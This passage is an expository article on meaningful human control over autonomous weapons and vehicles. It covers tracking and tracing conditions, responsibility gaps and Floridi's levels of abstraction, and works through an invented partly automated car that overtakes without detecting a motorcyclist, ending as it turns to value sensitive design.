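# Levels of abstraction for analysing meaningful human control over autonomous systems

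## What meaningful human control is and why the level of description matters

Meaningful human control is human control substantial enough that a system responds to people's reasons and someone is properly responsible for what it does. The concept applies to autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that carry out tasks with little or no human action while they run. Campaigners and diplomats first used it in arguments about weapons, and researchers have since applied it to automated cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and software that screens job applicants. It has no agreed definition. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that people broadly share the ideal but disagree about what it takes in practice.

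### Where the term came from

Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works on the control of weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the policy debate in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. A defence minister had just promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought such an attack could be entirely legal, provided the controlling system weighed the legal principles properly.

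Article 36 argued that nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters. A requirement for "human control" would therefore exclude almost nothing if a few mission settings could satisfy it. This is why the organisation added the word "meaningful" and insisted on control over *individual attacks*. For each attack, it wanted planners and operators to have information about the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's effects and the grounds on which a system had suggested a particular object as a target. It also wanted an operator to start the attack by a positive act, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack to be accountable for the outcome.

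In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the discussion. By 2014 the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" had reached the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, often without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, complained of this in *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*. Some speakers meant control over weapon systems, some meant control over critical functions such as selecting targets, and others still meant control over individual attacks. A weapon could therefore meet the requirement under one of these readings but not another.

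Roff and Moyes (2016) derived the requirement from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates to those talks. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer signals, without a clear awareness of the situation, does not exercise substantive control. Article 36 (2015) had already made much the same point about buttons to British members of parliament.

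Roff and Moyes deliberately leave open what counts as meaningful human control between two extremes, a machine that nobody controls and a button that somebody presses blindly. They use the word "meaningful" to signal that the policy community still has to work out what kind of control it needs. Their own suggestions are fairly concrete. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the setting in which it will run. People should be able to act and intervene in time, which may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may have to come from another system when no human is fast enough. Finally, somebody should be accountable to a known standard.

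### The responsibility gap

Control matters here largely because responsibility depends on it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual way of dividing blame for what machines do. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it takes on responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible for the defect. Machines that keep learning after delivery disrupt this arrangement.

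Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose its route. The vehicle falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle was acting on data it had gathered only after landing. Matthias argued that in cases like this, nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume responsibility for them.

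Matthias anticipated the objection that somebody chose to build a learning machine in the first place. He considered a parallel case in which an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He allowed that the manufacturer may be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treated this as separate from responsibility for the lift's behaviour that day.

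Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch in which leading theories of responsibility allow one to assign less responsibility than strong intuitions call for. Such a gap exists when nobody is a fitting person to hold responsible for a harm, although it seems that somebody should be. Some harms without a culprit leave no gap, such as a storm destroying a house despite every reasonable precaution, because nobody reasonably expects a person to answer for them.

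Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist. Some argue that responsibility takes several forms, so somebody may still owe an explanation or an apology when nobody deserves blame, which closes the apparent gap. Da Silva seems right to reply that an explanation does little for a victim whose complaint is that nobody can offer redress. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps", where it is difficult to identify whom to blame, and "control misalignments", where the problem is the control itself. Even on that view, there is good reason to examine how people arrange control before any harm occurs.

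### Tracking and tracing

Much later work builds on the philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). The account is based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an action if the decision-making mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone acting out of a phobia may fail to respond to reasons, while someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons that belong to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count autonomous machines as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

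Tracking requires a decision-making system to be, demonstrably and verifiably, "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices or layers of software stand between a person and the final effect. These reasons may be proximal, such as a reason to brake now, or distal, such as a plan or a social norm. They may also be the reasons of someone other than the operator. For example, a car might have to follow the traffic rules set by legislators rather than its driver's own interpretation of them.

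The test for tracking is counterfactual. Suppose a commander relies on a system to find out whether children are near a target. The system would report children if they were there and would not if they weren't, and its behaviour would change if the commander's moral reasons for attacking changed. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, in which the mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. A good record is not enough to establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

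Tracing is the condition that one can trace the system's actions to at least one person who understands its capabilities and effects and their own moral responsibility for it. The person may be a designer, a programmer, an operator or whoever deploys the system, and must meet two requirements at once:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its use may bring about in the world.
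- The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally, with blame for instance, because of the system's effects and the role they hold.

People don't have to meet these requirements at the moment harm occurs. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice when the crash happens, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

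An autonomous system can meet the tracking condition without meeting the tracing condition. Suppose that an autonomous weapon reliably picks out the right targets wherever its commanders send it, and would hold fire if their reasons changed. Its programmers know its limits exactly but consider its use the commanders' responsibility. The commanders agree but, because they lack training, think the weapon can do much more than it can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this split between programmers and commanders and find a responsibility gap in it, because no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

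A variation on their example from the Falklands War shows the reverse. By their account, a British defensive system classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because allies used that kind of missile, although Argentine forces had fired this one. The commanders' reason was to stop enemy missiles, but the system responded to the make of the missile. If an officer had known of this weakness and accepted responsibility for relying on the system anyway, tracing would hold but tracking would still fail.

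Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. An indiscriminate weapon that a commander knowingly uses for an unlawful attack may meet both, since it serves the commander's reasons and the commander is plainly culpable.

### Why a person in the loop does not settle the matter

A person is "in the loop" when a system needs that person's action before it can proceed. On this account, such a person may still lack meaningful control. They may be able to influence one part of the process but not the parts that matter more morally. They may also have too little information or too few options, be unable to respond properly under pressure, or misunderstand what the machine can do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that human oversight is fragile in practice, even where a system offers clear points at which to intervene, because attention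 drifts, anomalies become familiar and vigilance erodes.

Whether a human must always be in the loop is more contentious. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a human must make a decision close in time to each attack. M. Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep enough control even if no human takes part at the moment of engagement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven side with Roorda on the principle, arguing that control in the morally relevant sense does not require closeness in space or time. In their clearest example, a car that cannot safely deal with cyclists might remain under meaningful human control if planners gave automated vehicles separate lanes, where they would not meet cyclists.

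They disagree with Roorda about whether existing procedures suffice. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in this battlespace, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off at once. An official duty to make these judgements does not give anyone the ability to make them. They conclude that robots able to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would fall outside meaningful human control. For weapons, the claim that nobody need be in the loop is therefore narrow, and it conflicts with Article 36's demand for a positive human act at the start of every attack.

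### One system, different verdicts

Whether an operation appears to be under meaningful human control depends on the level at which it is described. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) gives the example of an air strike, taken from Ekelhof's research on military targeting. A pilot flies at night, through cloud and heavy rain, towards a military compound. Specialists have already vetted the target, estimated the collateral damage and recommended GPS-guided bombs. The onboard computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot authorises the release, and the bombs guide themselves. At the level of pilot and aircraft, a human is in the loop but cannot see the target or check the estimate, and Umbrello denies that this is meaningful control. If the description instead covers who planned, vetted and authorised the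 strike, there seems to be plenty of control, spread across the organisation.

Umbrello concludes that the pilot is the wrong place to look for meaningful human control, and that existing accounts have largely concentrated on one level of description at the expense of the other. Roff and Moyes also want people to build in control before, during and after the use of force, but they deny that orders from higher up can replace human judgement about the particular attack. Part of the disagreement depends on how long information remains accurate. The planners' vetting of a fixed compound may well still be valid when the weapon is released, but vetting becomes outdated when the target is moving or the weapon searches a wide area for hours, and then somebody nearer to the event has to judge.

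Many failures of control also start where levels meet, according to *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response. For example, an organisation turns a principle such as human oversight into a procedure, and designers turn the procedure into a prompt that the operator has to confirm. This adds formal oversight, but the operator may have lost the practical means to interrupt or disagree. Longo warns that the operator nearest the system tends to be blamed unless the organisation specifies who is accountable for what.

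A level of abstraction is the set of features chosen to describe a system, leaving out the rest. An analysis of control needs at least four levels. The value level covers the goals, values and legal duties that the system should serve. The organisation level, which Umbrello calls the operational level, covers who plans, authorises, supervises and reviews the system's use. The design level covers who specifies and builds the system, and how. The interaction level covers what passes between person, machine and surroundings while the system runs.

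An invented case can connect them. A partly automated car is overtaking on a two-way road and fails to detect a motorcyclist. It gives no warning and keeps steering as though the road were clear. The driver, who has been supervising the car, must notice the error and correct the steering in time.

Any figures for this case are also invented, but the situation is realistic. Liu and He (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, call it a silent failure, in which the car keeps driving on a model of the road that is no longer accurate, without prompting the driver to take over. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, staged the same kind of failure in a driving simulator because partial automation gives drivers less to do but leaves them legally responsible.

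At the value level, everyone agrees that the car should avoid hitting the motorcyclist and that the driver is legally answerable, so the case may look settled. At the design level, much depends on whether the driver can override the steering by pulling on the wheel. The organisation level includes the people who approved a car that can fail without warning and those who taught the driver what to expect of it. At the interaction level, the driver may still have had no sign that anything was wrong until the motorcycle was alongside, even with a clear legal duty, good training and a wheel that is easy to override.

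## Choosing the levels of description

The first step in analysing control is to decide which features of the system to describe. Two people may agree that a driver was "in control" while one is thinking of the law and the other of the steering wheel. The philosopher Luciano Floridi's *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2008) offers definitions that make this choice explicit. He developed the method with the computer scientist Jeff Sanders while they were trying to define an agent, and their *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004) contains an earlier version. Part of the inspiration came from computer science, where people who build a system in levels need some assurance that the levels behave consistently.

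### From a variable to a level

A typed variable is a name together with the set of all values it may take, which Floridi calls its type. It becomes an observable once somebody states which feature of the system it represents. Suppose a researcher in Oxford and another in Rome both use a variable *h*, whose values are rational numbers, for a person's height. The first measures it in feet and the second in metres. They have the same typed variable but different observables, because *h* takes different values for the same person.

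An observable can be something an analyst constructs for the analysis, such as who is legally answerable for an accident, and nobody has to see or measure it. But it must have definite values. "Adequate supervision" is not yet an observable, because nobody has stated which values it can take or what each would mean.

Choosing the values means deciding what matters. For a traffic light in Rome, the type {red, amber, green} may be enough. In Oxford, red and amber also light up together for part of the cycle, so the type needs a fourth value, red-amber. Neither type includes the light's brightness or how long it has been showing a colour. An engineer building the light would want a number for the wavelength instead.

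A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. The definition does not rank levels or order the observables within them. For instance, a wine taster's level might contain acidity and colour, while a buyer's contains price and supplier, and both describe the same bottle. Floridi calls an observable discrete if it has finitely many possible values and analogue otherwise. A level that contains both kinds is hybrid.

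A description needs more than a list of observables, because not every combination of their values can occur. If four observables give the colours of the four lights at a junction, their types allow all four to be green at once, but working lights are never all green together. The behaviour of a system at a given level is a predicate, a condition on the observables that is true of exactly the combinations that can occur. A level together with its behaviour is a moderated level of abstraction.

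Floridi uses chess to show how much a choice of observables can hide. One spectator can see which pieces stand on each file, the columns that run from one player to the other, but not where along the file they stand. This spectator sees no change when a rook moves along its file, and captures seem to happen at random. A second spectator, who sees only the rows, is equally baffled. Together they can reconstruct every position and every move. Similarly, a driver's failure to react may look inexplicable only because the description of the accident leaves out what the driver could see.

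### Linking levels

To combine levels, one needs a gradient of abstractions. This is a finite set of moderated levels, with a relation for each pair that states which observables, and which of their values, go together. The relation from one level to another must be the reverse of the relation back. There is also a condition of consistency. Let *p* be the behaviour at the more abstract level, *q* the behaviour at the more detailed level and *R* the relation between them. One first translates *p* into the terms of the detailed level:

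P_R(p)(c) = there is some *a* such that R(a, c) and p(a)

Here *a* stands for values at the abstract level and *c* for values at the detailed level. The condition is that *q* implies P_R(p), which means that whatever can happen in the detailed description must correspond to something the abstract description allows.

In the case of the traffic light, the abstract level contains only the colour and the detailed level only the wavelength. Each colour *c* corresponds to a band of wavelengths between a lower limit λ_c and an upper limit λ_c′, so the relation is:

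colour = c if and only if λ_c ≤ wavelength ≤ λ_c′

If the light could also shine blue, the detailed behaviour would include a wavelength that matches none of the three colours. The condition would fail, so the two descriptions would not form a gradient.

Floridi describes two special types of gradient. In a disjoint gradient, the levels share no observables and all the relations between them are empty, as with separate descriptions of a house's telephone line and its plumbing. In a nested gradient, each level refines the one before it. Only neighbouring levels are related, every detailed value belongs to exactly one abstract value, and every abstract value has at least one detailed value belonging to it. The two descriptions of the traffic light form a nested gradient.

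### The overtaking case at four levels

The table applies these definitions to the partly automated car that overtakes without detecting a motorcyclist, with two or three observables for each of the four levels. All the values are invented. Steering torque, in newton metres, measures how hard the driver turns the wheel.

| Level | Observable | Possible values | Value in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
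| Value | Room for the rider | kept, not kept | "kept" is the requirement |
| Value | Person legally answerable for the driving | driver, manufacturer, nobody | driver |
| Organisation | Overtaking under automation | permitted, not permitted | permitted |
| Organisation | Driver's preparation for silent failures | none, written warning, practice | written warning |
| Design | Steering torque that hands authority to the driver | any positive number of newton metres | 3 newton metres |
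| Design | Smallest gap the car should leave beside a road user it has detected | any positive number of metres | 1.5 metres |
| Interaction | Smallest sideways gap between car and motorcycle | zero or more metres | 0.6 metres if nobody corrects the steering |
| Interaction | Torque the driver applies | zero or more newton metres | 0 until the driver notices |
| Interaction | Warning from the car | given, not given | not given |

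One relation links the value level to the interaction level. If *g* is the smallest sideways gap during the manoeuvre, then:

room for the rider = kept if and only if g ≥ 1.5 metres

Somebody has to choose the number 1.5, because it does not follow from the idea of keeping a rider safe. Writing down the relation shows where they made that choice. It also turns a statement about values into one that can be checked on the road. The requirement "room = kept" translates into g ≥ 1.5, but the uncorrected manoeuvre leaves a gap of 0.6 metres, so the consistency condition fails.

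For Floridi, a failure to match the phenomena means that the analyst has described the behaviour wrongly or chosen unsuitable observables. But the value level here contains a requirement rather than a description, so the analyst may have described everything correctly and the car may still not do what it should. Engineers would say that the car does not meet its specification.

In this case, the figure of 1.5 metres stands for two different observables. At the design level, it is the gap that the car should leave beside a road user it has detected, while in the relation it is the gap that the rider needs, detected or not. The car can follow its programming perfectly and still pass within 0.6 metres of a motorcyclist it never detected. Someone who treated the two observables as one would wrongly conclude that the rider was safe.

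The four levels are not disjoint, since at least one relation between them is not empty. They aren't nested either, and each level contains facts that one cannot derive from the others. The driver's preparation is not a coarser version of any steering torque, and the value level is related to the interaction level directly rather than through the levels between them.

### Other things that people call levels

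Much of the confusion in this field comes from the word "level". Levels of organisation, for example, are layers that a system supposedly has regardless of who describes it, such as squads within a battalion or parts within an engine. Floridi thinks belief in such layers of reality is probably untenable, and he defends levels only as ways of describing things. The organisation level in the overtaking case is a set of observables, not a level of organisation in this sense, and a chief executive and a junior trainer may both appear in it.

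Levels of autonomy rank machines by how much they do without a person. In Floridi's terms, each level is one value of a single observable, so it leaves out nearly everything an analysis of control needs. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) reports that Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo reviewed several criticisms of using levels of autonomy to understand human control and agreed with them.

Distance from the action is also distinct from the level of abstraction. In 2019, Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio arranged people's reasons on a scale from distal to proximal. Calvert (2025) explains in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that these reasons run from why a system adopts a strategy to how it carries the strategy out. The scale sorts people and their reasons but does not select observables. For example, the engineer who set the handover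 torque at 3 newton metres is far from the overtaking in time and place, but the torque matters at the instant the driver pulls on the wheel.

Authors who write about human control often use "level" more loosely than Floridi does. Umbrello adopts the phrase "levels of abstraction" for his operational and design levels but lists no observables for either. He also grounds both levels in systems theory, which he treats as an ontology (a theory of what exists). This is close to the reading Floridi rejects. Calvert places society and regulators at "a higher abstraction level with a greater degree of complexity", whereas for Floridi a higher level of abstraction yields a model with less information.

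"Operational" is the most misleading of these terms. Umbrello uses it for the organisation level, which includes planning long before a strike, while driving research uses it for moment-to-moment steering and braking. Calvert generally associates proximal control with operation, but a summary table pairs "distal" with "operational" and "proximal" with "strategic / institutional", which seems to be a slip.

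The looser schemes are still useful for suggesting where to look. An analyst begins to define a level of abstraction in Floridi's sense by adding the observables.

### Five schemes compared

The oldest scheme that analysts might borrow comes from research on how people operate machines. In the 1980s, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described industrial plants using a five-level hierarchy of means and ends. The top level is the purpose of the whole system. The levels below it are, in order, abstract functions, such as balances and priorities; general functions; what the physical equipment does; and the equipment's form and location. For any item, the level above explains why it is there and the level below explains how it works.

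In the overtaking case, one could start with the purpose of arriving without hurting anyone, then go down to keeping a safe margin, detecting other vehicles, a camera, and finally the camera's position on the car. Each level gives the reasons for the one below it, while the causes of a breakdown tend to start at the lower levels and work upwards, as when a blocked camera makes the car miss a motorcyclist. The hierarchy is usually not nested in Floridi's sense, because one part can serve several ends, as when the same steering motor keeps the car in its lane and moves it out to overtake.

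Rasmussen's two questions help find gaps in any analysis. An observable is probably missing at a higher level if nobody can explain why the handover torque is 3 newton metres, and at a lower level if nobody can explain how the organisation's written warning is supposed to help a driver in traffic.

The Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels in 1985. A driver plans the journey at the strategic level, performs manoeuvres such as overtaking at the tactical level, and steers and brakes at the operational level. The levels differ mainly in timescale, from the length of a trip to fractions of a second. Calvert notes that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used them to describe meaningful human control of automated vehicles, because they make it easier to distinguish how different people exercise control. In the invented case, the driver's decision to use automation on this journey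 is strategic, the overtaking is tactical, and the pull on the wheel that might save the motorcyclist is operational.

*Accountability and Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2021) takes three layers from a model of cyberspace. The technical layer covers conditions the machine must meet, for example that people can later verify its output and the processes behind it. The socio-technical layer covers the operators' capacities and motivation. The governance layer covers the political institutions and mechanisms that oversee the system's use. The framework also divides each layer into the periods before, during and after a weapon's deployment.

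They combine the layers because each corresponding view of control falls short on its own. Engineers think of control as a feedback loop, as in a thermostat, that reduces the difference between a goal and an outcome. This is too mechanical to describe how a person stays accountable for an intelligent system. The socio-technical view covers one agent's power over another but does not explicitly include power over intelligent machines. The governance view depends on institutions that are often weak. Engineers, for example, have no clearly defined body to which they must account for the values in their designs. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* treats the distinction between the three layers as central and criticises an account of control that sorts everything by timing alone.

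| Scheme | Question it helps to answer | Levels | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Why is each part there, and how does it work? | purpose, abstract function, general function, physical function, physical form | who decides and who is answerable |
| Michon | Which part of the driving task is at stake? | strategic, tactical, operational | everyone except the driver |
| Umbrello | Who planned the use, and does the design respond to their reasons? | operational, design | situations that change after planning |
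| Verdiesen and colleagues | Which conditions keep a system under control? | technical, socio-technical, governance | which values the controls should serve |
| Calvert | Who can influence the system, and from how far away? | technology and its users; designers, training and surroundings; government, regulators and society | how the machine itself responds to reasons |

Umbrello acknowledges this gap in his scheme, especially for weapons on the ground. He looks for a remedy at the design level, which in practice means designing the weapon to respond to the commander who is present or supervising the mission. Giving what happens on the spot its own level seems simpler, and this is the main reason for having an interaction level.

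### Calvert's framework

Calvert's scheme comes closest to covering all four levels and includes a procedure for applying them. Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, three fields he picked from a shortlist of seven. He then compared meaningful human control with five related concepts, chosen after consulting six experts. The scheme synthesises other people's ideas, and he has not tested it in an experiment.

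The framework divides the world around an autonomous system into sub-systems and sorts them into three groups by their distance from the technology. The innermost group consists of the technology, its user and anyone who controls or supervises it remotely. Calvert calls the technology and its user a system of joint control, because they may share a task or take turns at it. The next group consists of the designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the surroundings, which include other road users. The outermost group consists of government, regulators and society at large.

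Control can improve in two ways:

- Explicit distal updating happens when people at a distance decide to change something, for example when a manufacturer sends out new software or an authority requires more training.
- Implicit proximal updating happens through learning, as a user gains experience or a machine adapts to what it encounters.

Calvert writes that users become increasingly able to exert control as they gain experience, but experience can also make them less vigilant. A driver whose car has overtaken safely a hundred times may watch the next manoeuvre less closely. The machine's own learning also reintroduces Matthias's responsibility gap. Proximal updating can therefore weaken control as well as strengthen it, and an analyst should not assume either effect.

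Nine principles underlie the framework. Two are the tracking and tracing conditions, both of which Calvert strengthens. The person must be able to act, as well as have the right understanding, to meet the tracing condition, and tracking should also include people's ability to contest how the system performs. He also wants analysts to distinguish distal from proximal influence and to state how far the system extends, including the interactions between its sub-systems. Analysts should use the concept both to design new systems and to evaluate existing ones, and provide for the two kinds of updating.

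The other three principles are that a broad range of stakeholders should take part in design and evaluation, that the roles of operator and machine should be clear, and that safety-critical systems should have redundancy, meaning a backup if a part fails. Calvert admits that redundancy was not previously part of the theory of meaningful human control, but adds it because a failure may be catastrophic.

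To apply the principles, Calvert groups them into a five-part procedure for drawing a diagram of the system. For the overtaking case, it would go as follows:

1. Identify the sub-systems and mark each as proximal or distal. The car and driver are proximal. The manufacturer, the people who prepared the driver and the authority that approved the car are distal. The motorcyclist belongs to the surroundings.
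2. Examine the proximal process. For each agent that can directly control the car, including the software, ask how well it can do so and how it might learn to do better. The driver can take over with 3 newton metres of torque but may not notice the need.
3. Examine the distal process. Ask who can change the design or the rules, whether such a change is realistic, and how anyone will evaluate the system in testing and in use. The manufacturer could forbid overtaking under automation through a software update, if reports of near misses ever reach it.
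4. Work out the tracing condition. Follow the chain of control from each person to the car and check that person's knowledge and ability, perhaps with a licence or certificate. This is also the point at which to look for backups, such as a second person or system that could step in.
5. Work out the tracking condition. Find where people's reasons enter the technical design and its later evaluation, and consider technical backups, such as one AI system that monitors another.

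The fifth part is the weakest. Calvert accepts that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because it depends on low-level details of the technical design that he leaves out of scope. An analyst could complete the diagram for the invented car and find every arrow in place, from the authority to the manufacturer, from the trainer to the driver and from the driver to the wheel, and the car would still pass within 0.6 metres of the motorcyclist. An arrow shows that one sub-system can influence another, but not whether that influence is strong enough or arrives in time. Determining that requires observables with values. The diagram is best used earlier, to check that the analysis includes every sub-system whose observables matter.

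The framework is generic, so Calvert suggests three further steps for adapting it to a field. Analysts first match the principles to the field's own constraints, then add its decision procedures and its ways of handling risk, and finally check the result with the people involved. In his example of an AI system that diagnoses patients, the analysis would have to specify whether the physician, the hospital or the provider bears ultimate responsibility for a diagnosis. Physicians might have to approve each diagnosis before treatment, with an alert whenever the system's confidence is low.

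### How many levels to use

Every extra level adds relations to check, because *n* levels form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four levels have six pairs, and seven have 21. Many of these relations may be empty, but somebody has to establish that. Floridi concedes that a complete description of a system might require an endless sequence of levels. He also points out that a single level with a more complicated type could in theory replace a whole gradient, though it would be less convenient to apply. No system has a correct number of levels, so the choice is a practical one.

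Merging levels can hide a failure, which is the argument for having more of them. Suppose an analyst dropped the interaction level from the overtaking case. Two drivers might then have identical descriptions, with the same legal duty, the same written warning and the same car. One sees the motorcycle in the mirror well before pulling out, and the other sees it only when it is alongside. The drivers plainly differ in how much control they have, so the description leaves out something that matters.

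This suggests a test for any choice of levels. If two cases match on every observable but deserve different verdicts, the analysis needs another observable, and perhaps another level. If an observable never affects the verdict, the analyst can drop it. A new level is worth adding when the missing observables belong together and different people have to supply the information. In the overtaking case, engineers know the handover torque, but only a study of real or simulated driving would show when drivers notice a motorcycle.

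By this test, two levels are too few for a car that can fail silently. Four are probably enough for most systems, although a long supply chain might justify separate levels for the company that trains a model and the company that builds it into a product. Calvert similarly allows analysts to split designers from manufacturers where they work separately.

### Does the verdict depend on the level?

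If the answer depends on the level, an interested party could pick the level that supports the answer it prefers. The manufacturer of the invented car might describe it at the design level, where a torque of 3 newton metres returns the steering to the driver, and conclude that the driver had control. The driver's lawyer might describe the interaction level, where the car gave no warning, and conclude the opposite. Both descriptions are accurate, which can make meaningful human control seem to be only a matter of perspective.

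Floridi replies that his method permits pluralism without relativism. People can compare and rank levels by asking whether they cohere with each other, whether each makes full use of the same data, and how well each meets the inquiry's requirements for explanation and prediction. Stating one's level therefore does not make it as good as any other. He compares the levels in a gradient to the interlocking answers of a crossword. Their consistency does not guarantee that one has found the setter's solution, but it drastically reduces the number of possible solutions.

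This reply works fairly well against the manufacturer. A description that includes only the handover torque cannot explain why a driver with a working steering wheel fails to use it. One that also includes the lack of a warning and what the driver could see can explain this failure and predict that other drivers will fail in the same way. The manufacturer's description is therefore worse for this purpose, not just different.

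The purpose of the analysis also limits the choice of levels. A set of observables cannot support a verdict about control on its own if it leaves either tracking or tracing unsettled. Analysts can also reduce the risk of a poor choice by choosing their levels before they know the outcome and giving a reason for each important feature they leave out.

The objection is still partly right, because Floridi's criteria concern explanation and prediction, while a verdict on control is partly a value judgement. Two analysts could accept every entry in the table for the overtaking case and still disagree about whether a written warning was adequate preparation. Floridi thinks that philosophical problems leave room for honest and informed disagreement, and that his method makes solutions explicit without settling them mechanically. In this case, the analysts would at least know that they disagree about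 the warning and not about the steering.

The computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen argues that levels of abstraction also need annotations, which lie outside the formal definition and specify what perspective to take towards a level. The entry "warning: not given" shows why this might matter. If the car had briefly displayed a small icon that the driver never saw, the car's log would contain a warning, but the driver would insist that there was none. Carefully stating what the observable represents would prevent this confusion in a single case, while an annotation such as "as available to the driver at the time" would prevent it for the whole interaction level.

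Floridi leaves open whether his method suits every system, and mentions minds and societies as possible exceptions. This doubt is relevant because the overtaking case involves both. The driver's preparation has only three possible values, and "written warning" covers both a driver who studied the manual and one who never opened it.

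## Turning values into testable requirements

In the overtaking case, somebody had to decide that a 1.5-metre gap counts as room for the rider. Value sensitive design is a method for making such choices deliberately, while engineers can still change the product. Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed it since the 1980s, at first for computer systems and their users. The method is based on the assumption that a technology's moral effects depend on its design as well as its use, as the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024) explains in *Design for values*.

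The method combines three kinds of investigation, which Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) describe in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*:

- In conceptual investigations, designers identify the people and values that a technology affects and define what those values mean.
- In empirical investigations, they use interviews, surveys and observation to learn what those people need and have experienced.
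- In technical investigations, they build solutions and evaluate how well these support the values.

Designers repeat these investigations and let them overlap. For example, a prototype may reveal a conflict that nobody mentioned in the interviews, and the designers then have to revisit their definitions.

The people affected include indirect stakeholders, who feel a technology's effects without using it. In the overtaking case, the driver is a direct stakeholder and the motorcyclist an indirect one. Designers should consult both, but van de Poel warns against accepting what stakeholders say without question. Some people think it is important to treat others differently because of their race, but this does not make discrimination morally valuable. Designers therefore have to find out both who holds a value and what reasons support it.

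### Moving up and down the hierarchy

A value such as privacy is too abstract to serve as a design requirement. Van de Poel distinguishes conceptualising a value, or defining it in general, from specifying it, or working out what it involves in a particular setting. The requirements for a health app, for example, depend on how privacy is defined. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need a way to choose who sees their data and to change their minds later. If it means that data should go only where people find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not an employer, the designers have to build those rules into the app.

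Van de Poel's values hierarchy has three layers. Values are at the top. Norms, in the middle, state what respecting a value requires in a given context. Design requirements, at the bottom, are concrete enough to build and check. Each element is *specified by* the elements below it and exists *for the sake of* the one above it.

The lower layers do not follow logically from the higher ones. In an example from Aizenberg and van den Hoven, stakeholders specify privacy through three norms: informed consent, confidentiality and the right to have one's data erased. They then translate informed consent into a requirement that people actively opt in. The same norms might be insufficient or irrelevant in another setting. The hierarchy does not resolve disagreements about these choices, but it lets people object to one link between layers instead of to the whole design.

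In the lecture *Design for values*, Van de Poel treats a specification as adequate if meeting its requirements counts as respecting the value. In his hierarchy for a sustainable biofuel, one norm is to avoid raising food prices. Making the fuel from inedible plants may not satisfy this norm, because those plants could still take land away from food crops. The hierarchy therefore also requires that the plants not compete for farmland.

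### A requirement for the overtaking car

In the invented case, the value is the protection of other road users. The designers turn this value into the norm that a passing car must leave a gap of at least 1.5 metres. A car could meet this norm by itself if it detected everyone on the road, but in a silent failure it does not detect everyone. The designers therefore also require that the driver be able to correct a drift towards another road user with at least 0.5 seconds (an invented figure) to spare.

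"To spare" needs a definition before anyone can test it. Let t_limit be the moment when the gap would shrink to 1.5 metres if nobody corrected the steering, and let t_correct be the moment when the driver's correction stops the gap from shrinking. The requirement is then:

t_limit − t_correct ≥ 0.5 seconds

Both times are observables at the interaction level. Engineers can record t_correct and calculate t_limit by replaying the manoeuvre without the driver's correction. A driver who meets the requirement also keeps to the norm, because the gap stops shrinking before it reaches 1.5 metres. The half second allows for conditions such as a wet road.

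The requirement is still incomplete. An average margin of 0.5 seconds could leave many drivers with less, so the designers must state what share of drivers has to achieve it. Tests can establish whether the car meets the requirement only if the designers also specify the speed, the lighting and how long the driver has been supervising.

"For the sake of" can stand for several relations, and the overtaking case contains all four that Aizenberg and van den Hoven take from van de Poel:

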